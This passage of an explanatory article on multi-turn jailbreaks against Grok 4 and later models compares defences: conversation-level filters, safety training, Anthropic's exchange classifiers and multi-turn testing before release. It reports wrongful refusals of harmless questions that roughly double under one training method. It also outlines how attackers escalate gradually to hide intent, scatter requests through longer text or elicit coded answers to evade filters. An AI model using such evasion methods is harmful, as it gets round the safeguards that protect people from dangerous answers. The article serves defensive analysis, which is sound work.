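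Both security firms had products to sell. SplxAI offers the software that strengthened the system prompt, and it declared Grok 4 "fully enterprise-ready" once the software had been applied. But by its own figures, the basic prompt raised the security score by 90 points and the software added three more. Pignati's page recommends NeuralTrust's products for all five types of deployment it lists. The page also says that system prompts are not enough because Echo Chamber and Crescendo work even when one is present. NeuralTrust's July test cannot support that claim if, as the same page says, it used no system prompt. The manual test in the academic paper gives the claim some support, because the researchers believed that the chat services they attacked had safety instructions.

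### Do the refusals matter?

Some readers of the LessWrong post doubted that Grok 4's missing refusals were a serious safety problem. One commenter argued that they had almost no bearing on existential risk, the risk that AI might kill or permanently disempower humanity, because that danger comes from how capable a system is. In the commenter's view, developers who train a model not to say ugly things protect their brand but learn nothing about whether a more powerful successor would try to take control.

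Another commenter replied that xAI itself relied on refusals. In its model card, xAI reported that Grok 4 had strong biological and chemical knowledge, but judged the risk of malicious use to be low because of its safeguards. If those safeguards did not work, xAI had failed at a basic protection it had chosen for itself, whether or not that affected the risk of human extinction.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts part of each argument. It describes misuse through a company's own service as a relatively small risk and predicts that most of the danger will come from future models. But it also argues that a company's present safeguards indicate how honest and well prepared the company is, because blocking such misuse is much easier than solving the problems those models will bring. Of NeuralTrust's three goals, only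 the toxin comes close to the chemical and biological misuse that most concerned xAI, and the attack succeeded least often on that goal.

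## What protects a model against attacks spread over many messages?

NeuralTrust got forbidden answers from Grok 4 by approaching its goal gradually, so a stricter check on each message would not reliably have stopped it. A better defence has to consider the whole conversation. Developers can build a filter or train the model to do this, and they can test for the weakness before release.

### Filtering messages or whole conversations

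A filter typically scores how harmful a text looks and blocks anything above a threshold. The invented scores below are for two filters with the same threshold, 0.70, during the same five-turn attack.

| Turn | Score of the message alone | Score of the conversation so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The filter that scores each message separately lets all five through, because none scores above 0.40. The filter that scores the whole conversation blocks the fifth message. It rescores the full text after each message instead of adding up the individual scores, so it can take account of what a bland message refers back to. Lowering the first filter's threshold to just below 0.40 would stop the attack too, but it would also block every harmless message that scores 0.40.

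*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests the same detector on recorded conversations with and without the user's earlier messages. When it read each user message alone, the detector missed 6.3% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 51.2% of the harmless ones. When it also read the user's earlier messages, the rates fell to 4.2% and 22.0%. These percentages fit a test of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations, which would mean the detector missed only three fewer harmful conversations. The drop in false alarms, from 42 to 18, is more convincing. Both versions read only the user's messages, but a filter against Echo Chamber should also read the model's replies.

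A filter that rereads the whole conversation at every turn needs more computation than one that reads only the newest turn. If all turns are equally long, it processes *T*(*T* + 1)/2 turns' worth of text over *T* turns instead of *T*, which is 1,275 instead of 50 for a fifty-turn conversation. Developers can avoid much of this by storing earlier results or shortening the text. *Defensive M2S* (2026) trains filters on compressed conversations. According to *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), that method caught 93.8% of attacks while processing 94.6% less text. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler condense each turn before a second component judges the sequence. They report half as many false alarms as Claude Opus 4.7 on 14,038 conversations.

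Filters can also cause delay. If a filter checks a finished reply before the user sees any of it, the user has to wait for both the reply and the check. A filter that checks the reply while the model is writing avoids most of the wait, but may stop the reply only after the user has read something harmful.

The most serious drawback of conversation-level detection is that it can block people who have done nothing wrong. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test of two such detectors on about 1,000 ordinary chats, with thresholds chosen to catch 90% of attacks in a benchmark. One detector flagged none of the chats, and the other flagged 11.6% or 20.0%, depending on which version of the benchmark was used to set its threshold. With a threshold taken from a different dataset, the first detector flagged all 120 chats in a sample, so a badly chosen threshold can make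 even a well-designed filter useless.

More context can make some filters worse. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) examines detectors that look for a typical "unsafe" pattern in a model's gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the model. On realistic harmless conversations, these detectors worked best when they checked one turn at a time, and got worse as they received more of the conversation.

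### xAI's safeguards after July 2025

On 15 July 2025, the LessWrong tester noticed keyword filters, the simplest kind of single-message filter. They seemed to cover chemical, biological and self-harm queries, but the tester wrote that they stopped none of the methods in the post. They would have been little use against an attack that avoids the filtered words.

The Grok 4 model card of 20 August describes more substantial measures. xAI had added a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks to the system prompt. It had also added AI filters that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm, child sexual abuse material and other subjects. In xAI's tests, Grok 4 answered harmful queries at a rate of 0.00 without jailbreaks and at most 0.01 with them.

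Those tests do not seem to cover NeuralTrust's kind of attack. xAI took thousands of queries that showed clear criminal intent and added a jailbreak to the user's message or to the system prompt. The card mentions no test in which a request builds up over several turns. The safeguards have a similar gap. Under the policy, Grok 4 should refuse requests that show a clear intent to do harm, and a multi-turn attack is designed to hide that intent. The card also describes the general filters as input filters, so they may not check the model's replies.

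*Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that system prompts gave reasonable protection against single-turn attacks but not against the multi-turn attacks Crescendo and ActorAttack. Its experiments did not involve Grok.

xAI's published tests did not include multi-turn attacks until a year after NeuralTrust's post. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) both describe single-turn jailbreak templates. The company then began trading as SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, from July 2026, includes multi-turn jailbreaks but combines them with single-turn ones in one figure. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives a separate figure for long attacks and names Crescendo as one of them.

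| Model | Date of card | Jailbreak test | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | Jailbreak added to one message | 0–1% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | Single-turn templates | 0–2% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Single-turn templates | 0–2% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Single-turn and multi-turn combined | 0.73% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Standard jailbreaks | 0.04% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Long attacks, including Crescendo | 1.0% |

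The 1.0% is low and is the most relevant of these figures, but the card does not report how many attacks the company ran, how many turns each one had, or whether the attacker could retry after a refusal. It does not mention Echo Chamber. It also gives no matching figure for Grok 4.5, so it does not show whether the model had improved against such attacks. On StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, Grok 4.6 complied with 3.9% of the requests, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5.

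The cards also contain reasons to distrust the earlier near-zero results. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI admitted that its previous cards had mistakenly reported results only for English prompts, although the test set covers six languages. Across all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 5–7% of plain harmful requests. Its new input filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge, but 20% when the testers added an attack to the same message.

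The Grok 4.20 card includes an automated audit in which a tool invents detailed scenarios to push the model towards misuse. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 cooperated in 14% of the chat scenarios, Grok 4.1 in 33% and the original Grok 4 in 19%. In the August 2025 card, Grok 4's answer rate on fixed templates was 1% or less. The two tests measure different things, but the gap shows that a low score on fixed templates is weak evidence of how a model behaves under other kinds of pressure.

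### Training on multi-turn attacks

Developers can also train the model to recognise a gradual attack. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, so if the conversation makes a helpful opening seem natural, the model never starts to refuse. They therefore trained models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then the reply.

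Half the training conversations were attacks, including Crescendo, and half were harmless. In one version of the method, a simple rule rewarded the model for making the right decision at the last turn. The table gives that version's results for two small open models. The attack columns show the share of attacks that succeeded, and the last two columns show the share of harmless questions refused in two standard tests, XSTest and XSB.

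| Model | All attacks | Attacks written by people | Refused, XSTest | Refused, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 40.1% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 9.6% | 41.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, before | 53.9% | 77.7% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, after | 6.6% | 24.8% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

The explicit decision mattered most. When the researchers removed it from a version of the Llama model but kept the assessment, the model resisted human-written attacks less well than it had with no defence.

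Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, but wrongful refusals at least doubled on one test and nearly doubled or more than tripled on the other. The trained models refused over half the harmless questions in XSB. These tests use harmless questions that sound dangerous, so wrongful refusals should be rarer in ordinary use. The attack figures may be too favourable because Ma's team replayed fixed scripts, whereas NeuralTrust's researchers changed their wording when Grok 4 refused. The method also adds some computation to every reply, because the model has to write its assessment first.

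In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 attack conversations and 3,000 harmless ones, 600 of which dealt with sensitive subjects. The average success rate over seven sets of multi-turn attacks fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. With the best competing defence, it was 31.4%.

Collecting thousands of attack conversations is expensive, and a model may learn to resist only the attacks it was trained on. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares its name with a different method, trained models using only single harmful requests paired with good and bad replies. Across five open models and seven multi-turn attacks, the attacks succeeded 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 52.8% for earlier training methods. Scores on two general tests of ability fell by at most 1.23 points. Single-turn training can therefore give some protection in conversations, although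 the circuit breakers in Microsoft's experiment did little against Crescendo.

### Filters that judge a reply in context

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a filter that a company has run on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier system that filtered the user's message and the model's reply separately. Attackers got around it by scattering a request through a longer text, or by having the model answer in coded language that looked harmless when read without the question.

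The researchers replaced both filters with an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply as the model writes it, in light of the preceding conversation. This was more robust but took 50% more compute, so they put a lighter filter in front of it. In the final version, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a filter that uses more compute.

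People tested each version by trying to find a single method that would get it to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
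|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The newer system clearly needs less computation, but the improvement in security is less certain because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. One discovery in 198,000 queries is consistent with a true rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand, a 95% interval that includes the earlier system's rate. As further evidence of security, nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in that much detail during about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version. Outside the bounty programme, however, experts did find such methods for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

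The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It includes justified refusals, so the rate of wrongful ones must be lower. The filter's narrow subject probably keeps the rate low, since few users ask about anything close to weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic did not build this filter to stop questions about petrol bombs or methamphetamine, and a filter covering every forbidden subject might block many more harmless conversations. Cunningham and colleagues give no separate success rate for Crescendo or Echo Chamber. Their results show that judging replies in context helps against determined attackers, but not how much it helps against these two attacks.

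### Testing over many turns before release

Multi-turn testing can reveal a weakness that single-turn tests miss, though it does not protect a model by itself. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran almost 7,000 multi-turn attacks across all the models.

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
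|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before replying, roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. A developer could turn it on without retraining the model, though reasoning takes extra time and computation. The researchers did not measure whether it also made Grok wrongly refuse more requests.

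The results for Nova 2 Lite show the opposite pattern, so multi-turn attacks are not always more dangerous. The two tests used different attacks, so the differences between the columns do not isolate the effect of spreading a request over several turns. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and system prompts of finished products, which may be why their figures for Grok are so much higher than xAI's own. They recommend that developers report results for each type of attack and review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. Eight of the 15 models would have needed a review.

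A low average can still hide a serious weakness, because an attacker needs only one method that works. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical or cyber attacks. For Grok 4.5, the cost was $58 across all the fields tested. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost above $14,000. These estimates assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools, and FAR.AI does not say in its announcement whether the attacks ran over several turns. Still, they show that Grok 4.5 could be cheap to break even though it complied with only 0.73% of the attacks in its developer's test.

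### What NeuralTrust recommends

In their January 2026 paper, Alobaid and colleagues suggest removing harmful material from training data, red teaming over many turns, and filtering both messages and replies. They don't measure how well any of these work, and they acknowledge limits to the first and third. Retraining is expensive, some harmful material will remain in the data anyway, and a model that has to detect misinformation needs examples of it. Filters are hard to make complete and work less well on subtle content such as misinformation, and attackers can evade some of them by swapping letters for similar-looking symbols.

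The paper says developers can add the filters through an "AI Gateway", the kind of product NeuralTrust sells. It gives no figures for how many Echo Chamber attacks such a gateway catches or how many harmless users it blocks, so the company's June 2025 statement that its gateway already covered the attack is still only a vendor's claim.
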